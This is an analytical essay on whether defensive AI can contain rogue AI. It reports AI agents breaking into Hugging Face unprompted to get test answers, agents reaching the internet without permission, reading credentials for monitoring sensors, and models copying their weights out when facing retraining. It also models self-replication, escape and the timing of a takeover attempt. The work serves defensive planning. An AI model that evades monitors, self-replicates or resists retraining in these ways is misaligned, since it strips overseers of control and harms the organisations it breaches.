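Physical weapons vary widely, and for some of them extra spending never helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that fires missiles to intercept incoming ones. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of success and every missile that gets past it hits the ship, an average of two missiles hit when each side fires ten, and twenty hit when each side fires a hundred. The advantage could return to the defender if the ship could put up a virtual wall of interceptors, but interceptors that close together would get in each other's way.

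Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible but far from certain that very large swarms of small drones would end up favoring the defender. Defending drones can hover, coordinate closely and attack several targets in turn, so they might be able to fill the air around whatever they are protecting.

These models assume that both sides already have weapons. A rogue AI would have to either build weapons, which gives defenders time, or take over someone else's. Physical security depends partly on digital security, because a successful cyberattack could turn the defenders' own drones against them.

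### Persuasion

Full coverage makes the least sense as a goal when defending against persuasion. People change their minds for good reasons as well as bad ones, so a defense that blocked every attempt at persuasion would be harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that, in experiments, AI-written content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing. Labeling content as AI-generated has not proven effective against manipulation, and people who know AI well or use it often are as easy to deceive as anyone else.

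An aligned assistant could warn its user about a manipulative message, as LeCun expects, but how much this helps depends largely on whether people are easier to persuade of true things than false ones. If they are, equal improvements on both sides would help the defender. Researchers don't yet know whether AI is equally good at persuading people of true and false things.

The number of targets also matters, because a campaign aimed at millions of people leaves evidence that journalists and researchers can study, while an AI trying to escape a laboratory may need to persuade only one employee in private. It can also try a different argument on each employee. Rules that require two people to approve a dangerous action would help more here than better arguments, since the AI would have to persuade both.

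### Is one undefended route enough?

A good defense in most of these domains may not be enough. Under what Otto and SammyDMartin call the *single domain theorem*, the whole defense fails if an attacker can win in any one domain where winning is enough for a takeover. In their example, an AI escapes from its training environment, convinces someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again. Strong defenses in other domains, such as an excellent vaccine program, would not stop this attack.

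The theorem is true almost by definition, but it affects where people should spend money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rogue AI tries four routes to catastrophe. Three have a 1% chance of success each, and the fourth, a biological attack, has a 50% chance, so the total chance of catastrophe is about 51%. Perfect defenses on the three 1% routes would lower the total only to 50%. Adding two defenses to the biological route instead, each of which independently stopped half of the attacks that reached it, would lower the total to about 15%.

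This is the idea behind layered defense, also called defense in depth or the Swiss cheese model, in which each slice has holes that the next slice covers. Otto and SammyDMartin illustrate it with an imaginary logistics AI that passes its safety tests while hiding a goal of gaining control. It copies itself onto other systems and breaks into warehouse controls. Network monitors detect the unusual traffic, a separate system detects the unusual use of computing power, and people isolate the AI in time. The story shows how layers could work but isn't evidence that they would.

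Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives the idea a mathematical form. Suppose an attacker must get through *n* layers, each of which fails with chance *f*, and makes *A* independent attempts. Then:

**Chance of a breach = 1 − (1 − *f*^*n*)^*A***

Ten layers of defense that each fail 43% of the time hold the chance of a breach to about 0.1% against five attempts. By the same formula, 25 such layers give the same protection against more than a million attempts. So a defender can offset a very large increase in attempts by adding a modest number of layers.

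The layers have to fail independently for this to work. If there is a 1% chance that a single flaw opens all of them, the risk can't fall below 1% no matter how many there are. Defensive AI could easily create such a flaw, since one model might be running several layers.

A clever attacker also learns from its failures. In Lohn's most extreme case, each layer stops the first attempt but fails on the second, so 25 layers fall after 50 attempts. The defender can counter this by detecting the attacker while it is still learning. Lohn calculates that 15 layers would hold off 100,000 separate attackers with less than a 5% chance of any breach, if each layer takes 20 attempts to break on average and the defender detects 5% of attempts. Doubling the detection rate cuts that chance to about one in a hundred million.

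Lohn assumes that the defender repairs every broken layer after detecting an attacker, and that attackers don't share what they learn. The second assumption fits rival criminals better than copies of one rogue AI, which could pool their discoveries. Against such copies, defenders would need to change their defenses often so that what one copy learns is soon out of date.

Layers of defense can also reduce the number of domains in which a single victory is enough for a takeover. If a power company keeps offline backups and can run its equipment by hand, a successful cyberattack causes a blackout that ends in days. Stockpiles of medicine and protective equipment can similarly limit the harm from an epidemic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists backups and stockpiles among the ways to make society more resilient, but notes that there is little evidence about how well they work against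 harm from AI. They are still the best reply to the argument that an attacker needs to win in only one domain, because they help even when nobody foresaw the attack.

### What would shift the balance?

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, considers it more useful to ask how AI will shift the balance than which side it favors overall. One reason is that the balance can refer to several things, such as cost, damage or the power to threaten. Even cost is hard to estimate, since figures for offensive cyber operations differ by a factor of a million. Another reason is that the goal is to move the balance toward defense, whoever is ahead.

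Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors offense and nine that it favors defense, and considered how AI might affect each. For example, attackers need only one success and can choose their target and timing, while defenders design their own networks and can monitor them. Lohn concludes that AI will strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, so there is no single answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI in cyberspace. It adds that the outcome depends partly on choices about model access, research funding, and standards.

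In Lohn's model of layered defense, making attack and defense faster by the same factor doesn't change the chance that any one attack succeeds, but it lets attackers try more often. Defenders can respond by deliberately slowing some things down, such as by requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting how fast data leaves a network, and locking accounts after failed logins. These measures are somewhat inconvenient, but they don't require the defender to have better AI than the attacker.

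The need for reliability also slows defenders' adoption of AI. A hospital can't install a defensive AI that sometimes shuts down working equipment, while an attacker loses little when its tools fail. Agreed methods for testing defensive AI would let hospitals and power companies adopt it sooner, which would help protect machines that currently don't get fixes.

Restricting access to AI can help either attackers or defenders. If models refuse every question about hacking, security staff lose a useful tool, while attackers can switch to models they run on their own computers. In biology, too, the models that could help design a weapon also speed up work on vaccines and outbreak detection. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) therefore argues against suppressing these abilities indiscriminately. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a RAND researcher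 suggests a compromise in which large new projects would produce the biological data needed to cure diseases, but mainly legitimate scientists would have access to the parts that are easiest to misuse. This would help only if the restrictions come before the data spreads, because nobody can recall data that others have already copied.

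## How have AI defenders done against AI attackers so far?

The best-documented case of AI on both sides of an attack is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. No human had told them to attack the company. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were being tested on their hacking skill and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Hugging Face's AI helped the company detect the agents and work out what they had done, but it didn't keep them out.

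### The Hugging Face break-in

According to Hugging Face's technical report, quoted in *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*, the company recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, gives the dates of the attack and of Hugging Face's and OpenAI's announcements. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds the day OpenAI understood what had happened.

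| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first recorded action |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | The agents take their first recorded action | 0 |
| About July 13 | Hugging Face detects the intrusion, and the recorded activity ends | 4 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it | 7 |
| July 20 | OpenAI realizes that its own models were responsible | 11 |
| July 21 | OpenAI says so publicly | 12 |

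Each of the first probes looked too minor to escalate, according to SANS, which trains security staff. Hugging Face's alert-sorting models detected the break-in by connecting several weak signals. AI suits this job because no human team can read every alert. Even so, the attacking agents had days to work. Much of the intrusion took place over a weekend, so staff may not have seen some warnings until they came back to work. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

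AI probably helped most with the analysis. The record of the attack was full of misleading material, including the attacking agents' comments to themselves and test code that resembled malicious software. Within hours, Hugging Face's AI agents separated the real damage from this material and listed the credentials the intruders had touched. OpenAI accidentally checked this work on July 20, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its own investigation had found and learned that Hugging Face had already canceled them. Willison reports that this was how OpenAI discovered that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

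But the break-in succeeded. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI credits Hugging Face's staff and AI agents with stopping the activity. The repairs were ordinary, though, and AI seems to have helped mainly by showing where they were needed.

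Defensive AI also did not identify the attacker. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, believed at first that the company had caught the attack before the humans who started it got involved, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026), but no humans had started it. By the time this became clear, the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. This mistake did little harm, but a similar one between states could be dangerous.

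OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents earlier. On June 27, twelve days before the attack began, a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity, which staff traced to test agents leaving messages for one another. The staff on duty let the test continue. A month before that, another team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI's tools had worked, but it had no rule that such an alarm stops the test, so a better detector might not have changed anything.

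Around the time of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own systems. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. An attacker that wants to stay hidden might try to use such credentials to switch the sensors off or feed them false readings. Defenders therefore need a way to monitor their systems that doesn't depend on the network they are protecting.

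SANS suggests a simpler precaution, planting fake accounts, passwords and servers. AI agents can't easily tell these from real ones, and legitimate users have no reason to use them, so any use is a reliable sign of an intruder.

### Why the best models refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work. An investigator has to show the model the same malicious commands that an attacker would, and the safety filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. OpenAI had made the attacking models less likely to refuse so that it could measure their full abilities, which left the attackers with fewer restrictions than the defenders.

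Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It is *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Running the model itself also let Hugging Face keep the stolen credentials in the attack records from leaving the company. Hugging Face was somewhat lucky, since Z.ai had released the model only about a month earlier. Hugging Face now advises others to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

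David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, took the episode as proof that American companies should not limit their models on tasks that Chinese models perform freely. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. Its position is more convincing, because the filters failed by screening the request without information about who was making it, and removing them for everyone would help attackers too.

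Open-weight models have the same drawback, since criminals can download them as easily as defenders can. The Trump administration was then considering a ban on open-source models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*. A ban would have denied Hugging Face the model it fell back on, while attackers could have kept the copies they already had.

A better compromise is vetted access, in which an AI company checks who the defenders are before letting them use its strongest models for security work. After the break-in, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, and is helping Hugging Face's staff use the models to improve their defenses. But vetting takes time, so a company that applies in the middle of an attack may get access too late. Small organizations may not know to apply.

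### A contest in repairing software

The most precise results for defensive AI are about repairing flaws before an attack, and they come from the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Their AI systems then ran for about 143 hours without human help, and each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

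The organizers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, including some that hospitals rely on. They wrote most of these flaws by hand so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. A team could earn up to six points for a fix that left the program working, but only two for an input that proved a flaw existed. Late answers earned as little as half the points, and a team that submitted many wrong answers lost part of its score.

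Together the seven teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and fixed 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% and fixed 25%. The International AI Safety Report 2026 gives 77% for the same combined result, a figure from before DARPA corrected the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63. The teams also found 18 real, unplanted flaws and wrote fixes for 11. A fix took 45 minutes on average.

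These results are impressive, but they also show that fixing flaws lags behind finding them. If a system has 100 flaws, and an attacker finds 86% of them while the defender has fixed 68%, the attacker can expect to have about 28 flaws to use. Today's models are better at both finding and fixing flaws, but the attacker still benefits whenever fixing lags behind.

DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task. According to a slide in *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* by Trail of Bits, the team that came second, a task means any successful answer, including a proof that a flaw exists or a correct verdict on someone else's bug report. Repairing a flaw therefore cost more. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 flaws they fixed (43 planted and 11 real). The figure is that high partly because seven teams were often working on the same flaw. It is still cheap for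 software that millions of people use, since companies sometimes pay outsiders hundreds of thousands of dollars just for reporting a serious flaw.

Nobody was attacking the teams in the 2025 final, however, so it measured how well AI can repair software without interference. It provides little evidence of how well AI would perform while an intruder was interfering. In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, the competing systems attacked each other while defending themselves.

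The teams have since used their systems on software that people depend on, and by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slower to accept help. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some companies did not understand how the tools would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were enough, and others were interested but couldn't get permission.

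### The attacks of fall 2026

For most of 2026, AI seemed to produce more repairs than attacks. Large software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand in a month. As late as November 3, officials had not seen a matching rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

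Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes the tools involved, which direct AI models through an intrusion. Developers built them for security testers, who attack a client's network with permission. Criminals and state-backed groups now run them on cheap open-weight models or on illegally resold access to other models. One such tool was reportedly used in an October breach of the European Commission.

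These attackers are faster and more thorough than people working without AI tools, and they learn from failures immediately. But they have not exploited any new kind of weakness, and they generate so much network activity that they are easy to detect. The NCSC judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

Most of the victims seem to have missed routine precautions, such as canceling a forgotten access key. AI can help find such a key, but so can a careful employee with a list. Against these attacks, then, AI probably adds little to well-run ordinary security. It could help much more at organizations that have neglected the basics, if they can be persuaded to use it.

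The judgment may not hold for long, because it describes attacks with cheap models. On December 1 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it built with advice from the NCSC. The network follows many good security practices and has no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in, failed every attempt. Two newer OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that successful attacks by GPT-6.2 Astra, the stronger of the two, had a median cost of $168, and that the fastest took a little over five hours.

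AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. No security team was watching the network. The NCSC thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks on a real network, but detection helps only if they respond in time.

The same day, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that progress in AI changes the risks for all organizations. The agency now wants them to fix internet-facing systems within hours, not days, and expects open-weight models to reach similar ability during 2027. The basics of security will stay the same, but people may no longer be fast enough to carry them out without AI.

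### New tools for defenders

Defenders have more AI available than they did in July. AISI spent two weeks using leading models to search a copy of its own research platform for setup mistakes. It found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Bomey and Sabin report that Microsoft, Cisco, Google and CrowdStrike have introduced AI models for security work.

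Nvidia's September platform for monitoring and quarantining AI agents works on the systems where the agents run, so it would have been more useful at OpenAI, where the July attack started, than at Hugging Face. But it restrains only agents whose operators choose to install it. A criminal has no reason to do so, and a rogue AI that copied itself to another computer would leave the monitor behind. Monitoring also takes extra computing power, because security models run alongside the agents they monitor.

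AI companies have also proposed a common system for reporting incidents and preserving records, which would give investigators something like a flight recorder. Such a system might have shortened the eleven days OpenAI took to recognize its own models' work. But some security teams are already overwhelmed by the number of products available.

Governments are also interested in letting AI act without waiting for a person. Britain is building a system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. But Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders cannot yet rely on autonomous agents.

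*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out Chismon's reasons. An attacking agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the stolen password works or the malicious program reports back. A defending agent gets no such signal, and its mistakes can shut down live equipment. Chismon wrote that company directors might see little difference between such a mistake and an attack.

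The NCSC suggests that organizations start with low-risk jobs, such as having AI summarize reports for human analysts. Before they give an AI more authority, it suggests they consider how far the AI's actions reach, how much harm those actions could do, how critical the affected systems are, how predictable the AI is and whether anyone can undo a mistake. By these standards, sorting alerts and reading logs are low-risk jobs compared with shutting down a hospital's network to stop an intruder, which helps explain why defensive AI started with alerts and logs.

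### How far the evidence reaches

None of these attackers is known to have been trying to seize power. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to get the answers to a test. Most of their actions failed, and they ran potentially destructive commands in the company's cloud systems only as simulations, according to a Hugging Face employee whom Forlini quotes. An AI trying to do harm would have had no reason to be so cautious. In the fall attacks, the AI was doing what criminals and governments wanted, so it was not rogue.

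The attacking models were also not far ahead of the best models available to defenders. The fall attackers mostly relied on cheap models, while vetted defenders could use much better ones. Hugging Face faced a harder opponent, since the main attacker was an OpenAI research prototype more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face analyzed the prototype's actions with GLM-5.2, which reviewers had compared to the older GPT-5.5. Encouragingly, it contained the attack even with a somewhat weaker model.

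But Hugging Face's situation made defense easier. It owned the machines and could rebuild them, and the agents apparently were not trying to stay. OpenAI also controlled the prototype, which it deactivated and encrypted after the incident. Nobody could deactivate and encrypt a rogue AI that had copies running on thousands of strangers' computers.

Known cases probably make defenders look better than they are, because unnoticed attacks never enter the record. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, Schneier (2026) considers AI that hacks on its own more dangerous than AI that people direct, partly because people might never discover the hacking. When OpenAI reviewed the July incident, for example, it found that its models had also entered four accounts on other companies' services. It was still notifying the owners of those services in late July.

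Controlled tests could avoid this problem, but of the two best so far, the AI Cyber Challenge had only defenders and Zero Energy had only attackers. A more informative test would put attackers and defenders on the same network, give the attacker the stronger model in some runs, and reward it for staying hidden.

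## How do near-peer and lopsided fights differ?

In the incidents of 2026, neither side was trying to wear the other down. But a rogue AI trying to survive would resist, either by disabling the defenders or by copying itself faster than they could remove it. The outcome would depend heavily on how evenly matched the sides were. In a *near-peer fight*, they have almost equal capability and resources, while in a *lopsided fight*, one side is far stronger. Nobody has data on a war between AI systems, so the two models below use invented numbers. They help illustrate which quantities matter, but they don't predict what would happen.

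### Lanchester's equations

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for how fast two armies destroy each other. M. Osipov had worked out similar ones in Russia a year earlier. Equations of this kind are called *attrition models*.

Suppose the aligned side has *A* units and the rogue side has *B*. A unit could be one running copy of an AI together with the computer it runs on. Each aligned unit knocks out *a* rogue units per day, and each rogue unit knocks out *b* aligned ones. If both sides aim at particular targets, each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are firing at it:

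**dA/dt = −*bB* and dB/dt = −*aA***

Here dA/dt is the rate at which *A* changes. *A* and *B* both fall during the fight, but *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant because its rate of change is −2*abAB* + 2*abAB* = 0. If this quantity is positive, the aligned side wins, and its size determines how many aligned units survive.

Under Lanchester's *square law*, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, because a larger force does more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire over more units. A force outnumbered two to one needs units four times as effective to match its enemy.

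Under the *linear law*, a force outnumbered two to one needs units only twice as effective to match its opponent. The law describes soldiers who fight one against one with spears, or who fire blindly into an area. Blind fire hits a large force more often than a small one, which cancels one of the two advantages of numbers. The equations become dA/dt = −*bAB* and dB/dt = −*aAB*, and *aA* − *bB* stays constant.

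For AI systems, the square law fits best when each side knows which machines the other is using, and the linear law fits better when both are searching blindly. In the earlier example, legal limits and caution cut a 99-to-1 lead in computers to the equivalent of about 10 to 1 under the linear law, but only to about 31 to 1 under the square law.

A hidden rogue AI could benefit from both laws. Military analysts have adapted Lanchester's equations to guerrilla war, in which hidden fighters can aim at soldiers who must fire back blindly. Suppose 100 rogue units are hiding among 10,000 machines. Each rogue unit can disable one defender every ten days, and each defender can clear one machine every ten days but has to pick machines at random. The defenders need more than 1,400 units to win. If they can narrow the search to 1,000 machines, they need only about 450.

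### Two fights compared

Suppose both sides can see each other and are equally effective, so that every unit knocks out a tenth of an enemy unit per day. A force of 1,000 beats a force of 500 with √(1,000² − 500²) = 866 units left, but it beats a force of 950 with only 312 left.

| | 1,000 against 500 | 1,000 against 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's surviving units | 866 | 312 |
| Combined losses | 634 | 1,638 |
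| Length of the fight | 5.5 days | 18.3 days |

The near-peer fight lasts 3.3 times as long as the lopsided one. Harm to bystanders, such as hospitals that lose their computers, might grow with the number of units fighting and how long they fight, in which case it would be 2.6 times as great in the near-peer fight. This is partly because the near-peer fight involves more units. But if the 1,500 units in the lopsided fight were split almost evenly, into 769 and 731, combined losses would still be about 1,260, twice as high as with the lopsided split.

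Small advantages also matter much more in a close fight. Suppose the 1,000 units are split evenly between two companies that don't cooperate, so the enemy can fight them one company at a time. The force of 950 now wins, with about 630 units left. A force of 500 would still lose, because the first company would destroy it and the second would never have to fight. Defenders can therefore tolerate some disorganization when they are far ahead, but not when they are barely ahead.

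### When the rogue AI can copy itself

Lanchester's armies only shrink, but a rogue AI could replace its losses by copying itself onto more computers. A second model describes this. Suppose the number of rogue copies, *B*, grows at rate *r*, and each of *A* hunters (units of defensive AI that find and remove copies) clears them at rate *c*:

**dB/dt = (*r* − *cA*)*B***

The rogue population shrinks if *cA* is greater than *r* and grows if it is smaller, so the hunters need to number more than *r*/*c*. If the copies double every day when nobody stops them, *r* is 0.693. If each hunter clears 0.3% of the remaining copies per day, *c* is 0.003, and the threshold is 231 hunters. Starting from 10,000 copies, the results are:

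| Hunters | What happens to the 10,000 copies |
|---|---|
| 200 | They keep growing, doubling about every 7 days |
| 231 | They stay roughly constant |
| 250 | One is left after about 162 days |
| 300 | One is left after about 45 days |
| 600 | One is left after about 8 days |

Here too, a narrow advantage makes for a long fight, which gives the rogue AI more time to do damage. The number of rogue copies running each day, added up over the whole hunt, is about 48,000 with 300 hunters but only 9,000 with 600. The hunters also have to remove every copy, because a single remaining one can grow back to 10,000 in about two weeks.

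In this model, pursuit helps by raising *cA*, and protection helps by lowering *r*, because repairing software leaves the rogue AI fewer machines to break into. If repairs double the copies' doubling time, the threshold falls from 231 hunters to 116.

The number of copies at the start affects how long the hunt takes but not who wins, provided that each hunter removes more copies whenever there are more to find. That assumption is probably too optimistic, and if hunters have limited capacity, a head start can decide the outcome. With 10,000 copies, the assumption requires each hunter to clear 30 a day. If a hunter can handle only 10 a day, 300 hunters can clear at most 3,000 a day while the copies produce about 6,900 new ones, so the hunters lose. They would have won if they had started before the rogue AI passed about 4,300 copies, which takes 12 days from a single copy.

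### How fast could a rogue AI spread?

In its 2024 *Rogue Replication Threat Model*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, treated AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat. At that time, the leading models could not complete every step of copying themselves. AISI divides the task into four abilities: getting the model's *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing them on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access without coming back under human control.

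*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026), from Palisade Research, tested several of these steps together. The researchers told AI agents to break into a server, steal its passwords, and install a working copy of a model there. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on a single specialized chip, copied itself in 33% of the attempts it didn't refuse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, up from 6% for a version released nine months earlier. The Claude models had no access to their own weights and copied another Qwen model's instead, so their results show how well a strong model can spread a weaker one.

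The copies could also make copies. Starting from one machine in Canada, Qwen3.6-27B spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy, with no human help after the first instruction. If every copy copied itself at that pace without failing, one copy would become 10,000 in about 12 hours. With *c* still at 0.003, stopping them would take more than 6,000 hunters, or about 2,600 if only a third of copying attempts succeeded.

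Real growth would almost certainly be much slower. The servers in the test had deliberately simple flaws and no other defenses, and the researchers told the agents where to find them. A rogue AI would have to find servers with suitable chips that it can reach and break into. Air and colleagues think this search will probably be the main bottleneck. If a copy needed ten days to find each new server, *r* would fall to about 0.07, and 23 hunters would be enough. The Morris worm of 1988 infected around a tenth of the computers on the internet within a day, but it was a small program that could run on ordinary machines. The larger Qwen model in the test takes up about 119 gigabytes.

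These obstacles are shrinking. Models that run on cheap hardware are getting better, and more servers have suitable chips. Newer models have also broken into Zero Energy, a network far better defended than the servers in Palisade's test, though they did not have to copy themselves there.

Speed matters because defenders often notice intruders late. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect a break-in. In that time, a rogue AI that doubles daily grows from one copy to about a thousand. In the example where each hunter can handle only ten copies a day, defenders would have two days left to act.

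Still, no AI is known to have spread this way outside a test. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes O'Reilly, a cybersecurity expert who was not involved in the research. He says malicious software has copied itself for decades, but as far as he knows, nobody has done this in the wild with a language model running on the infected machine. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not copy their weights or look for replacement computing power either, as the essay *on the loose* points out.

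### Could a larger group spread when a smaller one can't?

The copying model assumes that each copy reproduces at the same rate however many others there are. But AI agents can work together, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did when they shared discoveries on a message board. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model what happens when larger groups are better at hacking. In each round, the group makes a joint attempt to gain access to more computers. The attempt succeeds with chance *p*(*N*), which rises with the number of agents, *N*. A success adds *κ* new agents for each existing one, and a fraction *μ* of agents is lost in every round. With *τ* as the length of a round, the equation is:

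**τ dN/dt = *N*[*κp*(*N*) − *μ*]**

The group's growth rate is additions minus losses, as in the copying model. The group grows if its chance of success is above *μ*/*κ*. Since that chance rises with size, there can be a critical size below which the group dies out and above which it grows. Ecologists call this pattern the strong Allee effect and see it in animals that depend on cooperation.

In one example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but would need to succeed 20% of the time to replace their losses. Each doubling of the group cuts its chance of failure by only about 2.4% of its previous value, but the group can still sustain itself once it reaches about 463 agents. A company that tested 16 would see them die out and might wrongly conclude that the model is safe at any group size. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published tests of groups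 on cybersecurity tasks go up to only 16.

Defenders could also benefit from the critical size. If they can push the group below 463 agents, they only have to keep removing the same share each round for it to die out. They would not have to increase their effort to catch the last few.

Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and don't estimate whether today's AI systems are near such a threshold. In their model, computers to break into never run out, and a large group is no easier to detect than a small one. If large groups attract more attention, losses would also rise with size, and growth might stop or never begin.

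Money could remove another limit. *Self-Sovereign Agent*, by Qu, Zhao and colleagues, discusses AI systems that could earn enough to pay for their own operation and expansion without human involvement, though technical barriers remain. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) reports a similar warning about agents that never stop. An AI that rents computers as an ordinary customer might spread more slowly than one that steals them, but it would give defenders much less reason to look for it.

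### When the rogue AI is the stronger side

Adding defenders doesn't always help if the rogue AI is stronger. The table shows what happens under the square law when defending forces of different sizes fight 1,000 rogue units, with each unit on both sides equally effective.

| Defenders | Winner | Winner's surviving units | Combined losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rogue AI | 866 | 634 |
| 900 | Rogue AI | 436 | 1,464 |
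| 1,100 | Defenders | 458 | 1,642 |
| 2,000 | Defenders | 1,732 | 1,268 |

Going from 500 defenders to 900 more than doubles the losses, and probably the harm to bystanders, but the rogue AI still wins. Going from 900 to 1,100 lets the defenders win and adds little to the losses, and going from 1,100 to 2,000 makes the fight shorter and less destructive. In this model, then, a stronger defense that still loses can be worse than a weak one, because it adds to the harm of the fight (H in the formula for the change in risk) without preventing the catastrophe (P).

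This conclusion has two limits. First, a rogue AI that expects to lose more than half its units may decide not to attack, which is the kind of deterrence Buterin hopes for. Second, delaying a defeat can be useful. In the copying model, 10,000 copies grow to 10 million in 10 days if unopposed, but in 74 days against 200 hunters, which are too few to win. People could use the extra two months to repair software, disconnect important systems or build more hunters. If they start with 200 hunters and add ten a day, they reduce the rogue AI to one copy in 28 days, sooner than a constant force of 300 would.

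The extra time helps only if people use it and the rogue AI hasn't already done its worst damage. People have a chance to recover from a computer outage, but they might not from an engineered disease. Against a much stronger rogue AI, a defense that can't win is therefore most useful when it protects what people need to respond, such as communications and backups.

### Should a weak rogue AI strike early or hide?

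A rogue AI that is sure to lose a fight today has a reason to wait. It could make itself useful, gain access to companies and governments, and attack only once it was strong enough. But waiting is risky, because developers replace their models often. Otto and SammyDMartin describe a "blitz" in which an AI attacks during or shortly after its development, using its hacking skills before it has much power in society. They quote the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that a model due for replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of winning. An AI could also attack too early because it overestimates itself or wants something less than control of the world.

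Suppose an AI's attack has a 2% chance of success now and would have a 50% chance in a year. If the AI cares only about succeeding, it should attack now only if its chance of surviving the year is below 4%. Better detection makes survival less likely and can lower the chance below that threshold. This is partly good for humanity, since an attack now is much less likely to succeed than one in a year. But failed attacks can also kill people, especially if they target power stations or hospitals, and there could be more of them.

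Striking first helps most in a near-peer fight. Wayne Hughes of the US Naval Postgraduate School developed a model of missile battles in which ships fire in bursts and shoot down some of the incoming missiles. Suppose two fleets have ten ships each. Each ship fires three missiles and can stop two, and a single hit sinks a ship. If both fleets fire at once, ten missiles get through on each side and both fleets sink. If one fires first, it sinks the other and loses no ships. But against a fleet of 20 ships, which can stop 40 missiles, the same burst of 30 sinks no ships. Similarly, a large enough lead for defenders could remove much of a rogue AI's reason to attack by surprise, provided the AI knows about the lead and no single attack can get past all the defenders at once.

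A rogue AI can instead hide. In the copying model, hiding slows its growth but makes it harder to find. If it copies itself a tenth as often and hunters find its copies a twentieth as fast, the hunters need 462 units to stop it instead of 231. But growing from one copy to 10,000 then takes more than four months, even if nobody removes any copies, and defenders can use that time to fix the machines it would have moved to.

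Some evidence suggests that the prospect of replacement or retraining can make AI models try to escape. Air and colleagues cite tests in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that developers would replace them. In another experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then copied its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. But researchers had designed these artificial situations to provoke such behavior. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025, even though models' success at its replication tasks had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

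### How well do the models fit real fights?

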